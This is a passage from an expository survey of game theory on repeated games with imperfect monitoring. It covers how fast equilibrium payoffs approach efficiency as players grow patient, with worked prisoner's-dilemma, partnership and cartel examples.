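| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.87 |

Players with a discount factor of 0.999 and the weaker signal face a tighter limit than players with a discount factor of 0.95 and the better signal. The first pair would need a discount factor of about 0.9995 to make up for the difference in signals.

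The entry of 0.50 understates the problem, because the simplified formula cannot go any lower. The unsimplified inequality gives a tighter bound. In this game, the two players' payoff variances add up to at most five times the sum of their shares of cooperation. At δ = 0.95 and π = 0.51, the inequality multiplies the variance by about 0.03. Adding the inequalities for both players shows that the sum of their shares is at most 0.15 times itself, so it must be zero. These players can only defect forever, although a discount factor of 0.95 would easily support full cooperation under perfect monitoring.

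At the other end, the bound is too loose. Sugaya and Wolitzky compare it with what players can achieve in a version of the game with very short periods. An average payoff of 0.9 requires the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ to be at least 2, and they construct an equilibrium with that payoff once the ratio is about 340. If π = 0.6 describes the signals in units of a year, a yearly interest rate above about 8 percent rules out a payoff of 0.9, and a rate below about 0.05 percent makes it achievable. The theorems do not determine whether it is achievable at rates in between. The gap widens for payoffs closer to 1, because the general bound does not fully account for how hard it is to approach the efficient frontier.

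### When the ratio is large enough

Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse, a folk theorem in which δ and the signals can change together. It concerns feasible payoffs that give every player at least as much as some one-shot equilibrium, or some average of such equilibria. This set must have as many dimensions as there are players. For any chosen margin there is a constant k such that the players can attain every payoff combination that lies inside the set by more than this margin, in a perfect public equilibrium, if two ratios exceed k:

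- the detectability of every deviation that always departs from the prescribed action, divided by 1 − δ;
- the probability of every signal after every combination of actions, divided by 1 − δ.

In the 1994 folk theorem, the required δ can differ for each set of signal probabilities, whereas here the same k works for all of them. Together with the bound, this shows that patience and precision trade off in the same proportion in both directions. When the first ratio is small enough, play is close to a one-shot equilibrium. When it is large enough and no signal is very rare, nearly every improvement on one-shot equilibria is possible.

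A rare signal can make detectability misleading. Suppose an alarm goes off with probability one in a million if a player cooperates and one in a thousand if the player defects. Detectability is then about 1, higher than in the partnership with separate results, but 999 out of 1,000 defections go unnoticed. At δ = 0.99, a gain of 1 has a weight of 0.01, so to deter defection the alarm would have to lower the continuation payoff by about 10, which is more than any punishment in the prisoner's dilemmas above.

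The converse also assumes public monitoring with a product structure, which makes it easy to tell which player deviated. A more general version of the theorem replaces the product structure with a form of pairwise identification that must hold with some slack η, and requires 1 − δ to be less than a constant times η². Halving the slack divides the upper bound on 1 − δ by four.

Precise monitoring is not enough for efficiency if the players cannot tell who deviated. In the partnership with one joint result, detectability is again 0.5625, but under public strategies the partners never get more than 1.33 each. Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound allows higher payoffs because it must also hold for the blind game, where a mediator could use the same results in secret.

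For both continuous signals and sudden events, the detectability of a deviation in a short period of length Δ is proportional to Δ, and 1 − δ is about rΔ, where r is the interest rate. The period length cancels from the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ, leaving it proportional to 1/r. Partners who switch from monthly to daily decisions therefore come no closer to the folk theorem, even though their δ rises, while a fall in the interest rate does bring them closer. Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem thus contains a folk theorem that Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved for two patient players who act often, and extends it to any number of players. Sugaya and Wolitzky's result does not cover the duopoly that cannot collude, because the common price does not identify which firm deviated.

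### Large groups

In a large group, one member's action usually has little effect on what everyone sees. Adding members can therefore weaken incentives even if nobody's patience changes.

Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018) give a bound of the older, history-by-history kind in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*. They measure each player's influence with *differential privacy*, a concept that computer scientists developed to protect individuals in published data. Signals have this property, with parameters ε and γ, if a change in one player's action can raise the probability of any event by at most a factor of e^ε plus an amount γ. With stage-game payoffs between 0 and 1 and public signals, no player in a perfect public equilibrium can ever forgo more than

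δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ)

compared with their best one-shot reply.

For example, suppose a public report reveals the actions of 10 randomly chosen members out of 10,000. Then ε is 0 and γ is 0.001. At δ = 0.95, no member gives up more than 0.019 for the sake of the future, so play is close to a one-shot equilibrium in every period. At δ = 0.999, the limit is 0.999, which excludes almost nothing. If the group instead sees how many members chose each action, with a fixed amount of normal noise in the shares, ε + γ shrinks almost in inverse proportion to the number of members. Pai and colleagues point out that the bound also has a benefit, since it rules out repeated-game equilibria that are worse for everyone than the one-shot equilibria.

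Size alone does not prevent cooperation if there is no noise at the level of individuals. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) gives an example in which a public signal shows only whether everybody cooperated. If actions translate perfectly into results, each member's defection changes the signal, and this single yes-or-no signal can support cooperation in a group of any size. But if each member makes a mistake with some small fixed probability, somebody in a large group almost always fails to cooperate by accident, so one more defection hardly affects the signal. The number of yes-or-no signals the group needs each period to support cooperation then grows in proportion to its size.

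Sugaya and Wolitzky measure the information in the signals by their *channel capacity* C, the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the members' individual results from the signals. C cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible signals. With N members and individual noise, cooperation is impossible if (1 − δ)N/C is large, in the sense that the members' average gain from deviating must be close to zero, although a few members may still face strong incentives.

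Random audits come close to this limit. Suppose each member's result becomes public with probability C/N in every period, independently of the others. A folk theorem then holds if (1 − δ)N log N/C approaches 0. If a group audits a fixed share of its members as it grows, the patience this condition requires depends on the group's size only through log N.

Collective punishment is far less effective. Suppose a group has 1,000 members, each of whom gets a good result with probability 0.8 if they cooperate and 0.5 if they defect, and everyone is punished when fewer than 775 results are good. If all cooperate, they are still punished about 2.3 percent of the time. One defection raises that probability by only about 0.13 percentage points. With a penalty just large enough to deter defection, each cooperating member would therefore lose, on average, about 18 times what a defector gains.

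A lower threshold makes a single defection matter more relative to chance, but it also makes punishment extremely unlikely, so the penalty has to be larger. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that if all members' continuation payoffs move together along a line, cooperation requires 1/(1 − δ) to grow exponentially with N. They contrast this with how large groups tend to enforce agreements in practice. For example, the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-sanctioned cartel of more than 7,000 producers, monitors each member's sales and can fine those who break its rules or impound their syrup.

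## Whether every kind of imperfect observation slows convergence

The square-root loss at (2, 2) and the bound that relates patience to precision both assume full support, so no signal proves a deviation. Observation can also be imperfect because players often see nothing, even though what they do see is always accurate. Hörner and Takahashi show that such gaps do not change the rate of convergence.

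### Seeing everything or nothing

Under *all-or-nothing monitoring*, all players see the exact combination of actions with probability q in each period, and nothing with probability 1 − q. For example, an auditor might publish two firms' sales records in random months that the firms cannot predict.

Take a plan that works under perfect monitoring, and let the players repeat the current step of the plan whenever they see nothing. A player who is due v then still expects v after a blank period. If u is the player's payoff today and w the continuation payoff when the actions come to light,

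v = (1 − δ)u + δ(qw + (1 − q)v).

Collecting the terms in v and dividing by 1 − δ + δq gives

v = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δq) × u + δq/(1 − δ + δq) × w.

This is the promise-keeping condition for perfect monitoring with the lower discount factor δq/(1 − δ + δq). The same rearrangement applies to the payoff from a deviation, so the incentives are also the same. Players who see everything or nothing can therefore attain every payoff combination attainable under perfect monitoring at the lower discount factor. They may also attain others, since they can do something different after a blank period.

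In the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.98 and q = 0.1, the effective discount factor is 0.098/0.118, or about 0.83. Full cooperation under perfect monitoring requires a discount factor of only 1/3, so these players attain (2, 2) exactly, even though they see each other's actions in only one period out of ten on average. They cooperate until a defection is observed, then defect forever. Weighted by 1 − δ, the gain from defecting is 0.02. Defecting also lowers the expected continuation payoff by 0.98 × q × 2, so a q of about 1 percent is enough to deter it.

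Frequent actions do no harm here either. Suppose audits arrive at random, λ times a year on average, and the yearly interest rate is r. In a short period of length Δ, q is about λΔ and 1 − δ is about rΔ, so Δ cancels and the effective discount factor is about λ/(λ + r). It reaches 1/3 when λ is half of r, so at an interest rate of 5 percent, one audit every 40 years on average would sustain full cooperation. By contrast, the cartel that watches a noisy price cannot collude at all when its members act often enough.

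As δ approaches 1, the gap between the effective discount factor and 1 is about (1 − δ)/q, where q is the probability of seeing the actions in a given period. Seeing the actions a tenth of the time is therefore like being ten times as impatient, which changes the constant in the rate of convergence but not the exponent. Hörner and Takahashi add that this probability may depend on what the players do, as long as it is always positive, and that players may receive some other signal in the remaining periods.

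Very patient players can benefit from waiting for an occasional signal even if it is not exact. *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games* (Kim and Obara, 2023) compares a signal that players see in every period with a more informative one they see only with a small probability. Very patient players can ignore the periods without the better signal and use it when it comes, which lets them punish more efficiently.

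### Proof of a deviation, or only evidence

Partners who receive a signal every period can do worse than partners who usually see nothing. Suppose that each partner has a separate result that correctly shows their action 99 percent of the time. At δ = 0.98, the earlier circle calculation gives a loss of roughly 0.035 per partner, because incorrect results sometimes trigger punishment after both partners cooperated. With all-or-nothing monitoring and a q of 2 percent, the partners lose nothing, because they never punish after a period in which both cooperated.

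Fudenberg et al. make a more general distinction, calling a deviation *off-path* if it can produce a signal that never occurs when everyone complies, and *on-path* if it cannot. Players who want an exactly efficient payoff must deter on-path deviations with continuation payoffs that are themselves efficient. They can deter off-path deviations with any equilibrium punishment, even an inefficient one, because they will never carry it out.

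Susan Athey and Kyle Bagwell's duopoly model has both kinds of deviation. Two firms report their current costs to each other and then set prices, and their agreement assigns one price to each report. A price that doesn't match the report proves a breach, so the firms can deter this by threatening to return to one-shot competition. A firm that lies about its cost and then charges the matching price leaves no proof, and the firms have to deter such lies without wasting any profit.

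The evidence of a deviation does not have to show who deviated. Suppose two partners see one joint result, which is always good if both cooperate and bad with probability 0.1 if one defects. A bad result then proves that somebody defected, and both partners can respond by defecting forever. This deters defection if δ × 0.1 × 2 ≥ 1 − δ, or δ ≥ 5/6, and the partners get exactly 2 each.

Signals that prove both partners cooperated are less useful. If the joint result is bad with probability 0.2 when both cooperate and always bad when one defects, a good result shows that both cooperated. But bad results still occur by chance, and joint punishment lowers each partner's payoff by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, however patient they are. This is why Kawahara's version of the square-root bound still holds with such signals.

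The prisoner's dilemma with all-or-nothing monitoring is also an exception to the negative result in *On the Impossibility of an Exact Imperfect Monitoring Folk Theorem* (2007), which holds for almost every two-player game. Sufficiently patient players can attain the game's whole set of feasible payoffs at or above the minmax under perfect monitoring, so they can also attain it when they see the actions only some of the time.

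The exponent thus depends on whether a false alarm is impossible or merely very unlikely. This difference hardly matters at a realistic discount factor. If bad results in the 5/6 example also occur once in a million periods when both partners cooperate, the signals have full support and the partners cannot achieve exact efficiency, but joint punishment lowers each partner's payoff by only about 0.00001. Accordingly, the constant in the proof of the square-root bound shrinks with the square root of the smallest signal probability.

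Full support also does not determine how quickly payoffs converge when some rare signals are extremely strong evidence but not proof. Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest that convergence could be faster if such signals were common enough, since they become more useful as δ rises.

### When a player gets only the minmax payoff

Even under perfect monitoring, payoffs that give some player only the minmax lie outside Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem and can be harder to approach.

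The prisoner's dilemma causes no difficulty, even at (8/3, 0), where player 2 gets only the minmax payoff. At δ = 0.98, player 2 cooperates for the first three periods while player 1 defects. Player 2 loses one unit in each of these periods, and each loss raises player 2's payoff from then on. By the fourth period that payoff is about 0.062, just above the 0.06 that player 2 would get from a single defection, so both players cooperate for one period, and the plan continues in this way. If player 2 ever defects, both defect forever. Player 2 then gets 0, which is no less than the plan's payoff at the start, and player 1 loses nothing by carrying out the threat, since defecting is already the best reply.

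Punishment is expensive for the punisher in the game that Hörner and Takahashi use to show how slow convergence can be:

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays U** | 0, −1 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both minmax payoffs are 0. The feasible payoffs that give both players at least 0 form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1/2, 0) and (1, 1), where player 1 always gets at least as much as player 2. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 only by playing L, and loses one unit per period by doing so.

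To come close to (0, 0), the players must usually play D and R, and player 1 could then gain 1 by switching to U. Let v₁ be the lowest payoff that player 1 gets in any equilibrium. If player 1 switches, player 2 plays L for T periods, and then both return to the original plan. The punishment must be long enough to deter the switch:

(1 − δ^T)v₁ ≥ 1 − δ.

Player 2 must also be willing to carry it out, which requires a later payoff v₂ large enough to cover the cost:

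δ^T v₂ ≥ 1 − δ^T.

Since v₂ is at most v₁, the second condition also holds with v₁ in place of v₂. Multiplying the two conditions and cancelling 1 − δ^T gives δ^T v₁² ≥ 1 − δ, so v₁ must be at least (1 − δ)^(1/2). A longer punishment would deter player 1 at a lower v₁, but player 2 would then need a larger reward. Any reward to player 2 gives player 1 at least as much.

This argument assumes one particular form of punishment. Hörner and Takahashi's proof covers all subgame perfect equilibria and gives a weaker bound with the same exponent. At δ = 0.98, this bound implies that every equilibrium payoff is at least about 0.06 from (0, 0).

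They also prove that convergence is never slower than this under perfect monitoring, provided the feasible set above the minmax has full dimension. In their construction, the punishment lasts until the combined weight of its periods just exceeds (1 − δ)^(1/2), which takes 8 periods at δ = 0.98 and 72 at δ = 0.9998. More patient players punish for longer, but the punishment is a smaller share of their discounted future.

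The rate is slow only because threats must be credible. In a *Nash equilibrium*, which requires only that no player gain by deviating from the plan at the outset, the others can threaten to hold a deviator to the minmax forever, however much doing so would hurt them. The payoff from a deviation then exceeds the minmax by at most order 1 − δ, and payoffs converge at that rate.

The example also relies on coincidences in the payoffs. While player 2 plays L, player 1 gets 0 from either action, so the punishment can never push player 1 below the minmax payoff. Suppose playing U against L gave player 1 −0.1 instead. Player 2 could then play L for about ten periods and require player 1 to play U throughout, restarting the punishment after any refusal. Ten such periods cancel the gain of 1 at any level of patience. Player 2 loses about 10(1 − δ), and the distance from (0, 0) shrinks at the same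 rate. At δ = 0.9998 this is about 0.002, compared with 0.014 for √(1 − δ).

Hörner and Takahashi prove that nearly all games are like the altered one, in that convergence under perfect monitoring is at least as fast as 1 − δ for *generic* payoffs. An arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can remove any exception, while a small enough change to a generic game cannot create one. Some generic games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, attain the whole set exactly. Whether any game converges at a rate other than these three remains open.

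### Why noise is worst near the minmax

Under perfect monitoring, a punishment that holds player 1's payoff close to 0 occurs only after a deviation. But when signals are noisy and have full support, player 1's continuation payoff has to vary with the signal even while player 1 complies. When the continuation payoff is near its lowest possible value, it has little room to fall, so the variation mostly raises its average.

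The geometry behind the square-root rate also shows how much this matters. At a distance d from (2, 2), the curved boundary lets continuation payoffs move sideways by an amount of order d(1 − δ)^(1/2). Moving along the boundary near that point changes both players' payoffs substantially. Near (0, 0) in the game with L and R, the part of the boundary that limits player 1's payoff from below is almost vertical and leans by only an amount of order d, so moving along it changes player 1's payoff by only an amount of order d² (1 − δ)^(1/2). Incentives require a change of at least order 1 − δ, so d must be at least of order (1 − δ)^(1/4).

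Hörner and Takahashi prove that (1 − δ)^(1/4) is the slowest rate of convergence for any game that satisfies the full-dimension and rank conditions of the folk theorem. Their construction has to limit transfers because, when nearly all the weight is on player 1's payoff, offsetting one unit for player 1 requires a very large change in player 2's payoff. Capping transfers at x avoids this but causes a loss of order 1/x. The best compromise lets x grow like (1 − δ)^(−1/4), which leaves a distance of order (1 − δ)^(1/4).

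In the prisoner's dilemma with noisy signals, the whole payoff set converges at rate (1 − δ)^(1/3). The payoffs that are difficult to approach are (8/3, 0) and (0, 8/3). Near (8/3, 0), player 2 often has to cooperate while player 1 defects, and player 2's continuation payoffs must vary enough to make cooperating worthwhile. But the lower edge of the equilibrium set rises from (0, 0) to a point about d above (8/3, 0), so its slope is of order d, and moving along it again changes player 2's payoff only slightly.

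Continuation payoffs have more room to move than in the other game, however, because player 2 gets −1 today, far below the target. The average continuation payoff therefore lies inside the boundary by an amount of order 1 − δ instead of d(1 − δ). The room along the edge is then of order (d(1 − δ))^(1/2), and player 2's share of it is d times that amount. Setting this share equal to 1 − δ gives a d of order (1 − δ)^(1/3), or about 0.27 at δ = 0.98, ignoring the unknown constant. The proof suggests that small changes in the payoffs do not change this rate, but Hörner and Takahashi do not know whether it applies to generic games.

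The table lists the rates for games that satisfy the folk theorem's conditions. "Exact" means the players attain the payoffs once δ is high enough.

| What the players see | Efficient corners above the minmax, such as (2, 2) | Whole payoff set of the prisoner's dilemma | Whole payoff set in the worst game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | Exact | Exact | (1 − δ)^(1/2), or at least as fast as 1 − δ in generic games |
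| Every action with probability q, otherwise nothing | Exact | Exact | (1 − δ)^(1/2), or at least as fast as 1 − δ in generic games |
| Noisy public signals with full support | (1 − δ)^(1/2) | (1 − δ)^(1/3) | (1 − δ)^(1/4) |

The rates in the middle column also concern efficiency, since (8/3, 0) and (0, 8/3) are the ends of the efficient frontier above the minmax. The worst-game rates come from (0, 0) in the game with L and R, where both players would prefer (1, 1). Players can attain (1, 1) at any discount factor and under any monitoring because it is a one-shot equilibrium. The slow rate at (0, 0) therefore limits how severe an equilibrium punishment can be, not how efficient cooperation can become.

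## How the shape of the efficient frontier changes the speed

Players motivate each other by transferring future payoff from one to the other, and the shape of the efficient frontier determines how much total payoff is lost in these transfers. Under noisy public signals with full support, the gap between payoffs and (2, 2) shrinks only at the rate (1 − δ)^(1/2), partly because the frontier has a corner there. With the same signals, the gap to efficiency can shrink faster where the frontier is smooth and can disappear where it is straight.

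### Measuring the shape

The *order of curvature* at the target describes how the frontier falls away from a straight line that touches it there. At a short distance s from the target along the frontier, the frontier usually lies below the line by an amount roughly proportional to s^β, where β is the order of curvature.

| Shape at the target | β | s^β for s = 0.1 | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
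| Corner | 1 | 0.1 | Games with finitely many actions |
| Smooth curve | 2 | 0.01 | Many games with a continuous choice, such as how much to produce |
| Straight line | Unbounded | 0 | Games in which players can pay each other money |

A β between 1 and 2 describes a curve that bends more sharply than any circle but has no corner. If the frontier is smooth on one side of the target and drops away sharply on the other, the guarantee below uses the smaller of the two sides' β values.

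We can roughly estimate how the loss depends on β. Incentives require steps in continuation payoffs of order 1 − δ, and over the roughly 1/(1 − δ) periods that matter, these steps add up to a distance of order (1 − δ)^(1/2). If the frontier falls away by s^β at distance s, the players lose an amount of order (1 − δ)^(β/2). The exponent is therefore 1/2 at a corner and 1 on a smooth curve.

### A guarantee that depends on curvature

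In their 2025 paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that public equilibria can achieve these rates. Their Theorem 2 concerns targets on the boundary of the feasible set at which every player gets more than the minmax payoff and less than their highest possible payoff. The feasible set above the minmax must have as many dimensions as there are players. For each such target there is a constant c such that, for every δ close enough to 1, some perfect public equilibrium payoff lies within

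c(1 − δ)^(min(β, 2)/2)

of the target. For β up to 2, players cannot improve on this power at a corner or a curved point, unless the target is already a one-shot equilibrium payoff.

The theorem's identification condition extends the rank conditions of the 1994 folk theorem to games with infinitely many actions. For every combination of actions and every pair of players, there must be payments, based on the public signal, that make one player willing to take the intended action without giving the other a reason to change theirs. Similar payments must make the others willing to hold any player to the minmax payoff. A single upper limit on the size of the payments must cover all combinations of actions, because with infinitely many actions the required payments could otherwise grow without bound. If the minmax requirement fails, the theorem still holds for payoffs that are better for everyone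 than some average of one-shot equilibrium payoffs.

Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the part about pairs of players holds in some games they call *linear-concave*. In these games, each player picks a number from an interval, such as hours of work, and gets less and less benefit from each further increase. The average value of each public signal is a linear function of everyone's choices. The part about pairs then holds if every player's choice affects the average signals and no two players' choices shift them along the same line. Two measures of output that respond differently to each partner's work meet this condition, but a single market price set by two firms' choices does not, because both firms can only move it up or down.

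### Why a smooth frontier is faster

The geometry behind the square-root rate requires a circle of radius r, at distance d from the target, with rd at least of order 1 − δ. To get closer to a corner, the circle has to shrink along with d. On a smooth frontier, a circle of fixed radius fits just below the target, so d can shrink in proportion to 1 − δ as the players become more patient. If β is 1.5, the radius has to shrink, but only like (1 − δ)^(1/4), and the distance shrinks like (1 − δ)^(3/4).

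At δ = 0.98, (1 − δ)^(β/2) is about 0.14 for β = 1 and 0.02 for β = 2. The actual losses also depend on constants omitted here, so the loss at a corner need not be seven times as large.

The partnership with separate results shows how much the constants matter. Imagine a second game in which the top of the rhombus is rounded into an arc of radius 1, whose highest point gives each partner about 1.917. Suppose the actions at this point require the same transfers as joint cooperation. The table compares the losses in the two games, calculated as before and measured relative to each game's own efficient payoff.

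| δ | Loss per partner at the corner | Loss per partner on the arc |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| 0.999 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| 0.9999 | 0.008 | 0.0008 |

At δ = 0.99 the two losses are almost equal, although the powers of 1 − δ differ by a factor of ten. The loss is clearly smaller with the smooth frontier only when players are more patient than this.

The size of the arc matters too. With an arc of radius 0.1, the partners would do no better than at the corner until δ reached about 0.9999, because less patient partners need a circle larger than the arc. Now suppose the frontier approximates the arc of radius 1 with short straight edges that meet at angles of about 6 degrees. Each meeting point is a corner, so the exponent is eventually 1/2, but the faster rate applies until δ is about 0.9999. Modeling output as a long list of possible quantities instead of a continuous choice therefore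 changes the exponent, but may hardly change the loss at realistic levels of patience.

The speed can also differ between payoff points in the same game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the point (2.3, 1.1) lies on a straight edge of the frontier, so Theorem 2 guarantees a loss of at most order 1 − δ there, while the loss at (2, 2) shrinks only like the square root of 1 − δ.

### Straight frontiers and exact efficiency

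When the frontier is straight, players can move payoff between them without destroying any. This is why the partners who paid each other money after bad results got exactly 2 each. Players without money can sometimes do the same by changing who benefits in later periods.

*Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (Athey and Bagwell, 1999) analyses a cartel whose members privately learn their costs each period. Profits are highest if firms with high costs give up sales to firms with low costs. If there are finitely many cost levels, the cartel can attain exactly these profits whenever the discount factor is above some threshold below 1. In return for giving up sales, a firm receives a larger expected market share later, when the cartel favours it in dividing sales between equally efficient firms.

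For example, suppose two firms sell to a customer who will pay 10 in each period. Each firm's cost is 4 or 8 with equal probability, independently of the other firm and of earlier periods. If the cheaper firm always makes the sale, total profits average 5 per period. In half of the periods, on average, the costs are equal, and the total is the same whichever firm sells. By dividing these sales differently, the firms can split the 5 anywhere from (3.5, 1.5) to (1.5, 3.5), and these splits form a straight line.

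A firm with a cost of 8 could gain 1 on average today by claiming that its cost is 4. To prevent this, the firms promise a firm that reports a high cost a larger share of later sales in periods when their costs are equal. The promise must be worth at least 1, in units of the one-period weight. If it were worth more than 3, firms with low costs would claim to have high ones. The other firm loses what the promise is worth, so total profits remain 5. At δ = 0.9, the firms can attain every split from (3, 2) to (2, 3) by threatening to return to one-shot competition if either firm undercuts.

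This scheme depends on costs changing often enough. According to *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks* (2008), firms with two possible cost levels can earn the highest profits only if they are patient relative to how long the cost shocks last. One likely reason is that a firm whose cost will probably stay high gains less from a promise of future sales.

### Taking turns with a single noisy signal

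van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame (2013), in *Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring*, study players who get in each other's way, such as users of a shared server. One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which joint cooperation is worth less than taking turns. With illustrative numbers, the payoffs are:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
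|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 6 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

The efficient frontier is the straight line from (6, 0) to (0, 6), and the players stay on it by taking turns defecting while the other cooperates. Suppose they see one public result, which is good with probability 0.8 if exactly one player cooperates, 0.4 if both defect, and at least 0.8 if both cooperate.

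In the partnership with one joint result, such a signal led to a permanent loss because both partners needed an incentive. Here the player whose turn it is to defect is already playing a best reply, so only the other player needs an incentive. A bad result can therefore simply shift future turns to defect away from that other player.

The cooperating player could gain 1 by defecting, but this would raise the probability of a bad result by 0.4. To deter defection, a bad result must leave that player 1/0.4 = 2.5 worse off than a good one, in units of the one-period weight. A player who is due v but gets 0 today must be due v units more on average from tomorrow. A bad result leaves the player 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 units below that average. If v is less than 2, the player is then due less than v, and further bad results would eventually push the payoff too low to sustain. Each player must therefore get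 at least 2, so the players can exactly attain only the splits from (4, 2) to (2, 4).

The players need δ to be at least 7/9 to attain all of these payoffs. At (3, 3), a good result raises the cooperating player's continuation payoff by 3.5 units, and the raised payoff must not exceed 4. Once δ reaches 7/9, more patience adds no efficient payoffs. Van der Schaar and co-authors write that patience is rewarded, "but only up to a point".

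Noise therefore has a different effect here than at a corner. If the probability of a good result after joint defection were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the two continuation payoffs would have to differ by 5 units, and each player would need at least 4. The players' payoffs add up to only 6, so they could not attain any efficient payoff exactly, however patient they were.

van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame (2015), in *Efficient outcomes in repeated games with limited monitoring*, prove that this pattern holds for all two-player games of this kind with two signals and full support. Either the players cannot attain any efficient payoff at any discount factor, or they can attain the same part of the frontier at every discount factor above some threshold. The paper also covers larger groups and gives a rule for choosing whose turn it is. In each period, the players calculate a score for everyone from what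 each is still owed, the payoffs and the signal probabilities, and the player with the highest score gets the turn.

### Why exact folk theorems are still rare

*On the Impossibility of an Exact Imperfect Monitoring Folk Theorem* states that under imperfect monitoring, an exact folk theorem holds only for a set of two-player games with measure zero, so a game picked at random has zero probability of being in it. This may seem to contradict these examples, but the result does not affect the approximate folk theorem.

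An exact folk theorem would require that players can attain the whole frontier above the minmax, but in the examples they can attain only part of it. In the turn-taking game, each player's minmax payoff is 1, so the frontier above the minmax runs from (5, 1) to (1, 5). The players can attain (4, 2) but not (4.5, 1.5), even though that payoff pair is also efficient and gives both players more than joint defection. *On the Impossibility of an Exact Imperfect Monitoring Folk Theorem* does not rule out all efficient equilibria, and it characterizes them for almost every two-player game.

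A straight frontier is not enough for exact efficiency either. In the original prisoner's dilemma, the edge from (2, 2) to (3, −1) is straight, but player 2 cooperates at both ends. To stay on this edge under full support, player 2 would have to cooperate in every period, whatever the signals were. Player 1 could then defect forever and get 3, leaving player 2 with −1, which is below the minmax payoff. The same argument applies to the other edge, so these players never attain an efficient payoff exactly. In the turn-taking game, by contrast, the players can respond to a bad result by changing who cooperates next and still stay on the frontier.

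### Frontiers flatter than a circle

When β is above 2 but finite, the frontier is flatter near the target than a circle, so transfers lose even less efficiency. Theorem 2 still guarantees only that the loss is at most of order 1 − δ. Sugaya and Wolitzky's lower bound on the loss is much smaller, of order (1 − δ)^(β−1). For β = 3 and δ = 0.98, these powers are 0.02 and 0.0004, again ignoring constants. Sugaya and Wolitzky conjecture that for each such β, players in some game can achieve the faster rate, but nobody has proved it.

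The circle method cannot settle the question. Since rd must be at least of order 1 − δ, a distance d of order (1 − δ)^(β−1) requires a radius r of at least order (1 − δ)^(2−β). For β = 3 this is 1/(1 − δ), which is 50 at δ = 0.98 and grows without limit as δ approaches 1. Such a circle may fit under the frontier near the target, but it must eventually extend outside the feasible set elsewhere.

A proof would need a differently shaped set in which every payoff is sustainable, including those far from the target. A run of unlucky signals can move continuation payoffs along the frontier to a sharper curve or a corner, where further transfers lose more efficiency. The achievable rate may therefore differ between two games whose frontiers look identical near the target.

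## How much hiding signals gains when players are patient

Two partners who see only a joint result lose a fixed amount each period, but hiding the results lets that loss shrink towards zero as they grow more patient. When players can tell who deviated, public strategies already make the loss vanish. Hörner and Takahashi left open whether private strategies could make it vanish faster. They suggested that delayed punishments, which Olivier Compte had studied in 1998, might deter deviations with a smaller loss.

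Sugaya and Wolitzky showed in 2022 that the loss at a corner of the feasible set cannot shrink faster than (1 − δ)^(1/2 + ε) for any ε above 0, whatever signals the players see. This did not rule out that hiding signals could reduce the loss by a factor that grows more slowly than any positive power of 1/(1 − δ). In 2025 they showed that hiding signals can reduce the loss by a factor of order at most √(−log(1 − δ)) at a corner, and by at most a constant factor on a smoothly curved frontier.

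### The blind game

To cover every kind of secrecy at once, Sugaya and Wolitzky compare public monitoring with the blind game, in which a mediator alone sees the signals and privately recommends an action to each player. The mediator commits to a rule for basing new recommendations on past signals and recommendations. Each player knows the rule but sees only their own recommendations and actions, not their own payoffs, which could reveal what the others did.

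Every equilibrium payoff with public signals is also an equilibrium payoff in the blind game. Given any equilibrium with public signals, the mediator can carry out the players' strategies, including any coin tosses, and tell each player which action to take. If everyone obeys, actions and payoffs have the same probabilities as before. A player who could gain by disobeying could also have gained in the original game by making the same deviation and ignoring the extra information there, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

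The converse fails because information creates new ways to deviate, as when players can follow the score during a review.

Sugaya and Wolitzky allow every Nash equilibrium in the blind case but only perfect public equilibria in the public case. This comparison favours secrecy, so the difference is an upper limit on what players can gain from private strategies, private signals or late reporting.

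In some games, players gain nothing from private strategies unless the signals are hidden too. Hörner and Takahashi note that Nash equilibria and perfect public equilibria yield the same payoffs when monitoring has full support and a product structure. The partners with separate results meet both conditions, so they can gain only if someone withholds the results from them.

### The limit on the gain

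Theorem 1 of the 2025 paper concerns a target that maximizes some weighted total of the players' payoffs, with no other feasible payoffs reaching the same total. The target must not be an equilibrium payoff of the one-shot game, even when a mediator can recommend actions there. If the target is a corner, there is a constant c above 0 such that, for every δ close to 1, every equilibrium of the blind game falls short of the highest total by at least

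c × ((1 − δ)/(−log(1 − δ)))^(1/2),

where log is the natural logarithm. On a curved frontier of order β, with β above 1 and at most 2, the loss is at least c(1 − δ)^(β/2).

| Target | Smallest possible order of the loss with hidden signals | Order of the loss with public signals | Most that hiding can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner (β = 1) | ((1 − δ)/(−log(1 − δ)))^(1/2) | (1 − δ)^(1/2) | A factor of order √(−log(1 − δ)) |
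| Curve with β above 1 and up to 2 | (1 − δ)^(β/2) | (1 − δ)^(β/2) | A constant factor |

Ignoring constants, the logarithmic factor grows only from about 2.0 at δ = 0.98 to 3.0 at δ = 0.9999 and 3.7 at δ = 0.999999. For frontiers flatter than a circle, the public and hidden bounds do not match, so the comparison remains open.

### Why patient players cannot simply wait for better evidence

Sugaya and Wolitzky use a one-sided prisoner's dilemma to show that players can attain the logarithmic factor. This game also makes the proof of Theorem 1 easier to follow.

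| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 2 prefers L when player 1 cooperates and R when player 1 defects, so only player 1 needs an incentive. Player 1's result is good with probability 1/2 after cooperation and 1/4 after defection.

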